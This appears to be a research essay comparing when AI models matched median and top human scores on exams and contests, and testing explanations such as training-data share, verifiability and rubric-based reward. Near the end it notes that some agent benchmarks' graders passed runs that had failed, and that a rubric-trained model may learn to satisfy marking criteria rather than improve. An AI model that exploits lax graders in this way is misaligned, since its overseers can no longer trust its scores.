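At the 2026 mathematics olympiad, seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Huawei and Xiaohongshu received the problems after the contestants had finished, and Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded the AI solutions. The asterisk is there because it is unclear how far the two companies specialised their systems for the contest. Deedy Das, an investor, reported full marks from four other models in his own informal test, so specialisation may not have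 mattered much.

### Median first or top first

Measured against the median human score, the order is roughly the one people remember from 2023. GPT-3.5 had already reached that level in art history, psychology and GRE Verbal. GPT-4 then reached it in medicine, the LSAT and, less certainly, the bar exam. Models didn't reach it in programming until o1-preview, 18 months after GPT-4, or in olympiad proofs until July 2025.

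Law and medicine share a date because GPT-4 was the first model to reach human-level scores in both. There were only a few major releases in these years, and each raised scores in many subjects at once, so the table can't show whether law or medicine was ahead by a month or two.

When the yardstick is top human performance, GRE Verbal still comes early, as does the US biology olympiad, where GPT-4 scored at the 99th percentile or above. But programming moves up the order. o3 reached the 99.8th percentile on Codeforces in February 2025, before any model had a well-supported top result in medicine. The bar exam, the most famous success of 2023, has no entry in this column.

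How far programming moves up depends on how rare a result has to be to count as "top". About 14% of students get a 5 in AP Art History. On medical questions, o1-preview beat the estimated score of a 95th-percentile candidate. A perfect score at the 2026 mathematics olympiad put a contestant in the top 1%, and o3's Codeforces rating is in the top 0.2%. If the 95th percentile is enough, and practice questions count as an exam, models reached the top in medicine five months before they did in programming. There is no usable human comparison for medicine at the 99th percentile.

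The choice of contestants matters as much. Codeforces is open to anyone, so comparing it with the International Mathematical Olympiad makes programming look well ahead of mathematics. Olympiad contestants in the two subjects are a fairer match. In 2025, an OpenAI system came sixth against 330 contestants at the informatics olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) reported a gold-medal score at that summer's mathematics olympiad, where the coordinators graded its system's answers by the same criteria as the students' work. By this comparison, the two subjects were level in 2025 and remained so in 2026, when AI systems reached the top of both, though the winning programming system was specialised.

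### From the median to the top

The time between the two columns varies a lot.

| Subject | Median | Top | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | Nov 2022 | Mar 2023 | 4 months |
| Codeforces | Sep 2024 | Feb 2025 | 5 months |
| Olympiad mathematics | Jul 2025 | Jul 2026 | 12 months |
| LSAT | Mar 2023 | Sep 2024 | 18 months |
| Medicine | Mar 2023 | Late 2025 | about 33 months, or 18 on practice questions |
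| Bar exam | Mar 2023 | – | unknown |

Part of this reflects how often models were tested. OpenAI rated each of its new models on Codeforces, while nobody seems to have given the whole bar exam to each new model and compared its score with those of human candidates. On the law school finals, for example, a model could have reached the middle of the class at any point in the three semesters between GPT-4-turbo's results and o3's, so the time from median to top could be anywhere from zero to about a year and a half.

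Percentiles also hide how much a model improved. On Codeforces, OpenAI's models gained 450 rating points between GPT-4o and o1-preview, rising from the 11th percentile to the 62nd. They gained another 1,466 points between o1-preview and o3 but rose only 38 percentile points, because many contestants have ratings near the middle and few have ratings near the top.

A score at the 99.8th percentile is still below the best human scores. At the 2025 university finals, GPT-5 alone solved 11 of the 12 problems, as many as the best human team, and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last one after nine submissions. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2026, in an exhibition match sponsored by OpenAI, the company's system scored 8,300 points and the best human finalist scored 4,300. The Decoder reports that the system ran on a general model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness. Borys Minaiev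 of OpenAI said that six months earlier they could not have solved most of the problems.

The margin at the informatics olympiad was smaller. After the live win, the Nvidia researchers ran their standard search procedure five more times on the same problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports an average of 521.72 points and a range from 495.0 to 545.8. The human winner scored 498.27, so the lowest-scoring run would have come second.

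All of this is fast by historical standards. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to beyond the best players. Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) puts backgammon at about two decades and finds few clear cases that took only years, most of them in easy or narrow tasks. Grace expected general AI to take some time to cross the human range too, but allowed that it might differ if progress came from better algorithms or more training data. In programming contests, by contrast, general models took a little over three years to go from the bottom 5% on Codeforces to beating a field of finalists.

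### One scale for people and models

A table like this compares each model with whoever happened to sit that exam. Could one put models and people on a common scale instead? The usual starting point is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

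score = S(α(C − D)), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The scale sets the difficulty of WinoGrande at 0 and its slope at 1. WinoGrande tests common sense about what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale, so the formula predicts a WinoGrande score of S(1.60), or 83%. OpenAI had measured 87.5%. GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

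The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale by treating each group as if it were another model:

| Group | Capability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet, in this analysis |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

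The dates look plausible, but they are based on very few human scores. Most groups have two to four scores. The top performers have two, one from the best player on the GeoBench benchmark and one from the olympiad gold medallist who took MATH. The committees also have two, but one of those measures how often experts agreed with each other, not how often they answered correctly.

A small change in the estimate of human skill can also move the date by about a year. The lab places skilled generalists just below Claude 3 Opus, which came out in early 2024. In Ho and colleagues' fit, GPT-4 is only 0.07 below Claude 3 Opus, though it came out a year earlier. If skilled generalists were slightly weaker than the lab estimates, GPT-4 would have passed them in March 2023.

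The more serious problem is that the lab had to drop eight of the 38 benchmarks, which are easy for people and hard for models. With those included, average humans rank above domain experts. On WinoGrande, crowd workers deciding by majority vote scored 94%, which the formula converts to a capability of 2.75, above GPT-5. The experts mostly took very hard science questions and got some of them wrong. Nobody gave the average humans those questions, so their estimate stays high. Removing the eight benchmarks gives a sensible ranking of people, but it also removes much of the evidence against a single order.

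*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also objects that the distances on such an index come from modelling assumptions, much as with IQ points. This affects the forecast for 2027, which extends a straight line across the scale, but not the crossing dates, since stretching the scale leaves a model above or below the same people.

### Four abilities instead of one

A single ranking of ability can't show that models are better than ordinary people at some tasks and worse at others. Stanford HAI reports that on a benchmark of reading analog clocks, the best model got 50.1% right and people got 90.1%, at a time when models could win gold at the mathematics olympiad.

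In September 2026, the lab's researchers replaced the single capability with four abilities. Each benchmark gives every ability a weight of zero or more. If a person or model has abilities a₁ to a₄, and the benchmark has weights w₁ to w₄, difficulty d and guessing floor g, then

expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d).

The guessing floor is the score from picking answers at random, which is 0.25 on a test with four options per question. If such a test has a difficulty of 3 and draws only on scientific knowledge, with a weight of 2, someone with a scientific ability of 1 should score 0.25 + 0.75 × S(−1), or about 45%. With an ability of 2.5, the score rises to 91%. Skill at puzzles doesn't affect the score, so someone excellent at puzzles can now do very badly on this test.

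The researchers fitted the numbers and then named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most, rather than choosing the abilities in advance.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, hazardous biology and chemistry questions | Above every human group |
| Agentic work | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
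| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Above average humans, below experts |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown |

On the last row, people come out ahead, but only because nobody has run those old benchmarks on recent models.

Four abilities describe the data far better than one. When the researchers held back individual scores and predicted them from the rest, the improvement over a single scale was about 30 times its standard error. This is strong evidence against a single scale, but the positions of the human groups on the four scales are much less certain.

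Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of ability estimates. To get a single answer, the researchers assumed that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and favored estimates that put each new model above its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different solution, which fits the scores equally well. In that solution, the best models are still below average humans on puzzles but will soon have passed every human group on agentic work.

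None of the domain experts' scores comes from a puzzle benchmark. The finding that models are below experts on puzzles therefore relies on other people's scores, mainly the 98% that science and engineering graduates got on ARC-AGI, and on the assumption that experts would do at least as well. The scale for agentic work has the same gap. Its human groups are based on a handful of measurements, the clearest of which is the computer science students' 72.4% on OSWorld.

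The science result is also odd, because in this analysis every model since 2023 is above all the human groups, while on the single scale models passed domain experts in 2025. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 50.6% on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's tests, well below both groups of experts. The models probably rank so high because of the chemistry benchmark on hazardous knowledge, where people with relevant PhDs scored only 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%. The researchers think this ability reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science.

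Neither analysis uses human scores from a bar exam, a CFA exam or a Codeforces contest, so neither can confirm or overturn the order of the professions. But they do make it unlikely that one order holds for every yardstick. We can still at least say that one subject is ahead of another if models reached both the median and the top in it sooner. By that rule, GRE Verbal is ahead of programming and olympiad mathematics. Law and programming have no fixed order, because models reached the median in law first but there is no evidence that they also reached the top in law first.

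## Does a subject's share of the training text predict the order?

GPT-4 passed exams in medicine and law while it was still near the bottom in programming contests. If a subject's share of the training text set the order, that text should have contained more medicine and law than code. This is hard to check because OpenAI published a broad breakdown of GPT-3's training text in 2020 but has published nothing comparable for GPT-4 or any later model.

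### What OpenAI has disclosed

According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 60% of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 22% came from pages found by following links, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. These figures are for sources, so they don't show how much of the text was about a subject such as contract law. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the Wikipedia text about 3.4 times over but on less than half of the Common Crawl text, so a subject's share of the collected text can also differ from its share of the training.

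The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists types of sources, including code, patents and legal resources, but gives no percentages. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades these summaries from A+ to F, gives OpenAI's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

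The tokenizer used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the program that cuts text into tokens, provides some indirect evidence about their training text. A developer builds a tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large sample of text. The order of these merges is public and depends on the sample. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is common in code but rare in prose.

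In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a tokenizer's merges to estimate what kinds of text it was trained on. They searched for the mixture of code, web pages, books and other text that came closest to making each merge the most frequent pair at its step. For the tokenizer that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share, they estimated 62.6% code, 27.3% web pages, 6.8% books and 0.2% academic papers.

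Code was therefore probably a large part of both models' training text, but 62.6% is not a reliable estimate of its share. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training text, whereas the same method estimates that they made up 23.1% of the text used to train LLaMA's tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix of text.

### Open datasets as a substitute

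The best substitute for the missing figures is The Pile, an English dataset that the research group EleutherAI released for training language models. Many of its 22 parts belong mostly to one field. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, list the size of each part and how many times a model reads it in one full pass through the dataset:

| Part | Content | Size (GiB) | Times read | Share |
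|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | Medical papers | 90 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Books3 | Fiction and nonfiction books | 101 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
| ArXiv | Papers, mostly in mathematics, computing and physics | 56 | 2 | 9.0% |
| GitHub | Code | 95 | 1 | 7.6% |
| FreeLaw | US court opinions | 51 | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers on many topics | 32 | 2 | 5.1% |

The ranking depends on how often The Pile repeats each source. If each text appeared only once, Books3 would have a share of 12.2%, code 11.5% and medical papers 10.9%, so medicine would drop from first place to third. General web text, which makes up 28% of The Pile, covers every subject, and nobody has sorted it.

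*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset built from 30 sources, including medical papers, arXiv papers, code, books and 40 million pages of US court decisions. The dataset contains only text that is in the public domain or has an open licence, so copyright strongly affects each subject's share. It can include US court decisions, for example, but not most novels published since 1929. A dataset like this is therefore a poor guide to how much modern fiction a commercial model was trained on.

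Developers' training mixes also differ widely. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind kept code to 3% of the mix for its Gopher model because it wanted the model to train mainly on prose.

| Mix | Books | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 16% | No dedicated source |
| The Pile | 15% | 7.6% |
| Gopher | 28.5% | 3% |
| LLaMA | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's tokenizer (estimate) | 6.8% | 62.6% |

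The ratio of books to code is more than nine to one in Gopher's mix but about one to nine in the estimate for OpenAI's tokenizer. Any ranking of subjects by data share therefore depends heavily on which row one trusts.

### A rank correlation for six subjects

The Pile's shares still allow a rough test. The table below ranks six subjects by share, largest first, and by when a general model reached the median test-taker's score. The median for finance is unknown, so the table uses the pass mark instead. Tied subjects get the average of the ranks they occupy.

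| Subject | Share of The Pile | Share rank | Exam and date | Date rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 17.5% (papers and abstracts) | 1 | Licensing exams, March 2023 | 2 |
| English essays | 15.0% (books) | 2 | AP English, not reached by GPT-4 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 10.2% (arXiv and practice problems) | 3 | AIME, September 2024 | 4.5 |
| Programming | 7.6% (GitHub) | 4 | Codeforces, September 2024 | 4.5 |
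| Law | 6.1% (court opinions) | 5 | Bar exam, March 2023 | 2 |
| Finance | 0.1% (emails from the company Enron) | 6 | CFA Level I, March 2023 | 2 |

With x for the share rank and y for the date rank, both of which average 3.5, Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 for exactly opposite orders, is

ρ = Σ(x − 3.5)(y − 3.5) / √(Σ(x − 3.5)² × Σ(y − 3.5)²) = −6 / √(17.5 × 15) ≈ −0.37.

Subjects with a larger share of the training text reached human-level scores later, if anything, but that result depends on a doubtful choice of exam. GPT-3.5 had already reached the median on GRE Writing, so if that exam replaces AP English as the measure of English essays, the subject moves from last place to first and the correlation becomes +0.19. If AP English is kept but programming is given the tokenizer's 62.6%, which moves it to the top of the share ranking, the correlation is −0.43.

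These numbers are all weak evidence. If the dates were shuffled at random among the six subjects, the correlation would be at least as far from zero as −0.37 about 47% of the time. With six subjects and no ties, it would have to reach about 0.89 or −0.89 to pass the usual 5% test of significance. The order of the exams therefore gives the hypothesis no visible support, but the calculation can't rule out a real effect of data share.

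### Why code and books didn't help more

Programming is the hardest subject to explain by its share of the training text. GPT-3's training data had no dedicated source of code and GPT-3.5's apparently had a great deal of it, but GPT-3.5 still scored in the bottom 5% on Codeforces. The code probably helped with ordinary programming, since GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the short Python exercises in HumanEval. Hard contest problems usually require a new algorithm, which is rarely needed in the ordinary software that makes up most public code.

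Books have a similar problem, because an English exam asks for an interpretation of a poem or novel, and novels are not examples of such interpretation. Books3 also mixes fiction with nonfiction, and another part of The Pile consists of books from before 1919. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the amount of an author's writing available made almost no difference to how well a model imitated the author's style, even though the author's books are exactly the right training text for that task.

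Very different mixes of training text can also produce similar models. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on their openly licensed dataset. Both were competitive with LLaMA models of the same size trained with similar amounts of computation, although LLaMA's developers relied mainly on unlicensed web text. This overall comparison could hide differences between subjects, but it makes it less likely that small differences in a subject's share of the text explain gaps of a year or more.

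### Counting facts instead of subjects

Frequency has a much clearer effect on individual facts. When a model's training text is public, researchers can count how often a fact or number occurs in it and check whether the model does better on the common ones. Razeghi and colleagues did this for arithmetic in 2022 and found that models were more accurate with numbers that occurred more often. Multiplying 23 by 18 takes the same procedure as multiplying 24 by 18, so a model that had fully learned multiplication should do equally well on both, even if one number is more common. Kandpal's group found a similar link for trivia questions and concluded that it was partly causal.

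Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, who summarize both studies, asked when during training the effect appears. They trained 16 models, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, on The Pile. All the models saw the text in the same order, and the researchers saved 154 versions of each one along the way. They ran two tests:

- For arithmetic, they asked for sums and products of two numbers, the first from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. They averaged a model's accuracy for each first number and compared it with how often that number had occurred in the text the model had seen so far.
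- For trivia, they counted how often the main names in a question and its answer had occurred together.

The link between frequency and accuracy appeared about 45% of the way through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of the numbers and the least common tenth then kept widening. Models with less than a billion parameters did badly on common and rare numbers alike. A large share of the training text therefore seems to help little if the model is too small, which fits the near-random MMLU scores of the smaller versions of GPT-3.

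In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive. They counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared together in roughly 2 trillion tokens of training text. For OLMo-7B, an open model, the average count for each kind of fact had a correlation of 0.74 with the model's accuracy on those facts.

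They also looked inside the models for a simple linear rule that turns the internal representation of, say, France into that of Paris. The quality of this rule correlated even more strongly with the counts, at 0.82. A good rule consistently formed once the paired terms had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. With only three models, the effect of size on these thresholds is uncertain.

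In one exception, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing five examples, although a star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average in its training text. Perhaps that is because there are few constellations to choose from.

These results suggest that the number of times a fact appears in the training text matters more than the subject's percentage of that text. Suppose a rule of medical practice occurs 100 times in GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. At the same rate, it would occur more than 3,300 times in GPT-6 Astra's training text, which has at least 10 trillion tokens. The rule would go from well below OLMo-7B's threshold to well above it even though medicine's share stayed the same. This could help explain why newer models do better on obscure questions, such as those in the advanced sommelier exam, without any change in the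 mix of subjects.

Correlations alone don't prove that frequency is the cause, since common facts may also be easier. Biderman and colleagues ran a direct experiment on gender stereotypes. They repeated the last 7% of a model's training with the same text, except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On a test of whether models match occupations to stereotypical genders, a model with 6.9 billion parameters switched from preferring the stereotypical gender to preferring the opposite one. Changing a small part of the training text can therefore change a model's answers, but choosing pronouns is a much simpler task than passing an exam.

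None of this explains why models took longer to reach human-level scores in programming contests. Contestants need to know standard algorithms, but textbooks cover these, and GPT-4 had presumably seen them thousands of times.

### Text shaped like the task

The hypothesis becomes more plausible if one counts only text that resembles the task. That would mean questions with explained answers for a medical exam, rather than all medical papers, and problems with worked solutions for a programming contest, rather than all the code on GitHub. On this view, models could still reach human-level scores early in a subject with little text if enough of that text resembled the task.

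There is good evidence that the form of a text matters separately from its subject. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured how well models predicted text in 546 categories, using perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. One model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another with overlapping content. Picking tokens at random from its vocabulary would have given a far better score, about 50,000.

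The first collection contains plain text extracted from papers, and the second contains papers in LaTeX, the typesetting code that scientists write them in. A model can evidently predict research text well in one format and poorly in the other. But Magnusson and colleagues warn that a model that predicts a kind of text well doesn't necessarily have the skills of the people who write it. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about exam performance.

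Mathematics is a closer example. Gao and colleagues thought language models were bad at it partly because the training text contained few mathematics problems, so they included a set of practice problems in The Pile alongside the much larger collection of arXiv papers. OpenAI added practice problems to GPT-4's pretraining text for the same purpose. Some of them came from GSM-8K, on which GPT-4 scored about 35 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5.

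That effect may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI let GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5, reason step by step on this test, and GPT-4 was a stronger model in any case. Any benefit from the practice problems apparently didn't extend to the AMC 10. The clearest support may be UnifiedQA, which beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU after training on other question-and-answer datasets.

Contests and essays are again hard to explain this way, because both seem to have plenty of text in the right form. For example, AetherCode collected human solutions to contest problems, and GPT-4's training text included AP English Literature questions.

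Perhaps models needed text that includes the working behind an answer. A finished program usually leaves out the ideas that the contestant tried and rejected, and an essay leaves out the readings that its writer considered first. This explanation would fit the jump in contest results with the first reasoning models, which write out such working during training. But it no longer concerns how much people have written on a subject, and it is hard to distinguish from an explanation based on training with checkable answers.

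The hypothesis is also too flexible as it stands, because any failed exam can be explained afterwards by saying that the training text had the wrong form. A fair test would define "worked answer", count such answers for each subject in an open dataset, and only then compare the counts with exam results. A better test would be to train two identical models on equal amounts of medical text, one on papers and the other on exam questions with explanations. There doesn't seem to be a published test of either kind that covers the professional exams.

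### Synthetic data

Developers now produce large amounts of text in the form of tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected text after pretraining. Synthetic mathematics makes up 10.7% of this text, synthetic instructions 5.0% and synthetic reasoning 1.9%. By comparison, mathematics problems made up 1.2% of The Pile. The developers added this stage to improve basic capabilities, so they evidently expect such text to help, but the percentages don't show how much it does.

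OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate data for GPT-6 Astra. It also used specialised models to add text in subjects, languages, tasks and formats that had too little, and got experienced professionals to create examples of real work. A profession with few public documents can therefore have a lot of suitable training data, but outsiders can't tell which professions do.

Developers can add training text in subjects where their models do badly, so even if OpenAI published each subject's share of the text, it would be difficult to test on recent models whether a larger share leads to earlier human-level scores. Suppose models do well in subject A and badly in subject B, so a developer triples the text for B, and a year later models reach human level in B as well. B now has a larger share of the text than A but reached human level later. Comparing the two subjects would suggest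 that more text delays progress, even though the extra text made B's progress possible.

Kandpal and colleagues left out synthetic text, which avoids this problem and makes their dataset a better record of what people have written. The omission also makes the dataset a poorer guide to the training mix of a 2026 model.

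## Do checkable answers and question format predict the order?

A subject's share of the training text doesn't explain why models went from the bottom 5% of programming contestants to the top 1% within two years. Verifiability might, because a computer can mark programs and developers can train on the results. Task format is a separate explanation, and the two come apart once the questions are no longer multiple choice:

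| Task | What the candidate produces | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing question | A choice of option | An answer key |
| AIME problem | A whole number | An answer key |
| Codeforces problem | A program | Hidden tests |
| Olympiad problem | A proof in ordinary language | Expert judges |
| The same problem in Lean | A proof in code | A proof checker |
| Literature question | An essay | Examiners, who may disagree |
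| Freelance project | A finished product | A client or evaluator |

### Wei's argument

Jason Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but is easy to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. An essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write.

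Preparing an answer key or test cases can make answers easier to check. An answer key makes checking the answer to a competition mathematics problem trivial. Good test cases let a computer quickly check whether a program works, which someone would otherwise have to do by reading it line by line.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls the relationship proportional, though neither quantity has a unit. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

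- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

A neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step provides a lot of information. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that verifiability is the best predictor of what neural networks will learn to do well.

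By these criteria, programming contest problems are better training material than multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses are common in multiple choice, so training would often reward bad reasoning. A program is very unlikely to pass dozens of hidden tests by luck.

The fifth property matters because of how the training works. In a common method, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training favours those that scored above the group's average. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the probability of this for a pass-or-fail check. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p, it is

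p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

The probability is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time, 43% when it succeeds 10% of the time, and 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time. So a perfect checker helps little until the model can already solve some of the problems, and that ability has to come from pretraining or other earlier training.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to reword search queries. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of the groups of outputs had any variation in score. With a graded reward, based partly on experts' criteria, 44% did, and the trained model found relevant documents slightly more often.

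Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than the argument for it. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

### From GPT-4o to o1

The first reasoning model offers a better test. OpenAI broke down the results on GPQA Diamond by subject when it announced o1. The last column below gives the share of GPT-4o's errors that disappeared with o1:

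| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 82% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 41% |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 20% |

OpenAI's table does not give the numbers of questions, but only these numbers fit its percentages and add up to the benchmark's 198. The gain in biology is one or two questions out of 19, so it could easily be luck. The difference between physics and chemistry is much more reliable.

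All of these questions are multiple choice with an answer key, so neither format nor ease of checking can directly explain why physics improved twice as much as chemistry. Ease of checking could still explain it indirectly if more physics problems were suitable for training, for instance because more of them end in a number. OpenAI hasn't published which problems it used.

A simpler explanation is that physics involves more calculation, and writing out the steps helps most with calculation. *To CoT or not to CoT* (2024) describes this effect in ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. On MMLU, most of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Accuracy on other questions improved little or not at all.

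But o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, which include law, history and philosophy, so the gains were not limited to calculation. The overall gain was small, from 88.0% to 90.8%. o1-preview scored higher than o1, at 92.3%, so OpenAI's changes between the two versions helped with physics and chemistry but not with MMLU as a whole.

OpenAI also had people compare anonymous replies from GPT-4o and o1-preview to open-ended requests. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. The verifiability explanation predicts this pattern, but one would also expect it if step-by-step reasoning mainly helps with calculation, because the tasks that are easiest to check often need the most calculation.

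### Exceptions in both directions

GPT-4 passed exams in law and medicine with no known training on checkable answers, and the order of its multiple-choice results was mostly in place after pretraining. This doesn't refute Wei's law, which is about how easily AI can be trained to do a task, not what it can already do after pretraining. But it means verifiability explains how fast models improved after 2024 better than it explains which exams they passed first.

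Professional tasks are an exception in the other direction. Code grades nearly every task in Agents' Last Exam, but the best agent on the current version completes fewer than half of them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with the five properties within "the next few years", so it is too early to say the prediction has failed.

Long assignments may also be harder to verify than they look. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the automatic graders of three web-task benchmarks with a more careful checker. The benchmarks' own graders passed more than 20% of the runs that the careful checker failed. An agent trained on those grades would often be rewarded for failed runs.

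Time is another obstacle, because training requires producing thousands of solutions, and Wei's properties only concern how long it takes to check one. A model can finish an attempt at an AIME problem in minutes, while an agent may work on an engineering project for hours. If agents rarely succeed, they learn nothing from most of those hours. In June 2026, no agent completed more than 2.6% of the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam. At that success rate, all eight attempts would fail in about 81% of groups of eight, so their pass-or-fail scores would not vary.

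Models may also be improving faster than they seem to be in subjects without answer keys. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a forum post, points out that people judge a model's experiment designs or research ideas by whether they are good enough to use. Suppose that usable work needs a quality of 70 out of 100 and that three successive models reach 40, 50 and 60. All three fail every time, so they seem to make no progress. Some of the early scores near zero on the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work, could have hidden such progress.

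### Training on rubrics

If checkable answers speed up training, developers have a reason to make more answers checkable. Since 2025, researchers have been trying to do this with rubrics like those that examiners use to mark essays. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earns:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

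An answer key is a special case of a rubric, one with a single criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding a common mistake at 0.9. Suppose a medical answer names the right diagnosis (essential), leaves out a follow-up test (important), explains a technical term (optional) and avoids recommending a dangerous drug (a common mistake). Its reward is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or about 0.76.

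Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters in several ways and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that comes with physicians' marking criteria. These are the results on 1,000 conversations that they kept out of the training:

| What the model trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| An overall mark from a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
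| A rubric that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In the rubric rows, the judge saw the criteria but gave one overall mark, which generally worked better than adding up criterion scores with fixed weights. The reference answer helped a lot with or without a rubric. Writing such an answer in advance is the kind of preparation Wei describes, and it still takes an expert or at least a stronger model.

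Rubrics also seem to work in several fields. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, had AI models write rubrics for about 110,000 questions in science, medicine, writing, chat and following instructions. They then used them to train a 14-billion-parameter model, with a separate final version for each field. The table compares these versions with the standard version from the model's developer and with GPT-5:

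| Benchmark | Marking | Standard version | Trained on rubrics | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Criteria | 46.7 | 69.3 | 67.2 |
| WritingBench | Criteria | 63.6 | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer key | 51.1 | 58.5 | 85.7 |

The small model beat GPT-5 on HealthBench but scored 27 points lower on GPQA Diamond. Training on criteria probably taught it to write answers that satisfy criteria, including those in HealthBench, rather than to give better medical advice than GPT-5.

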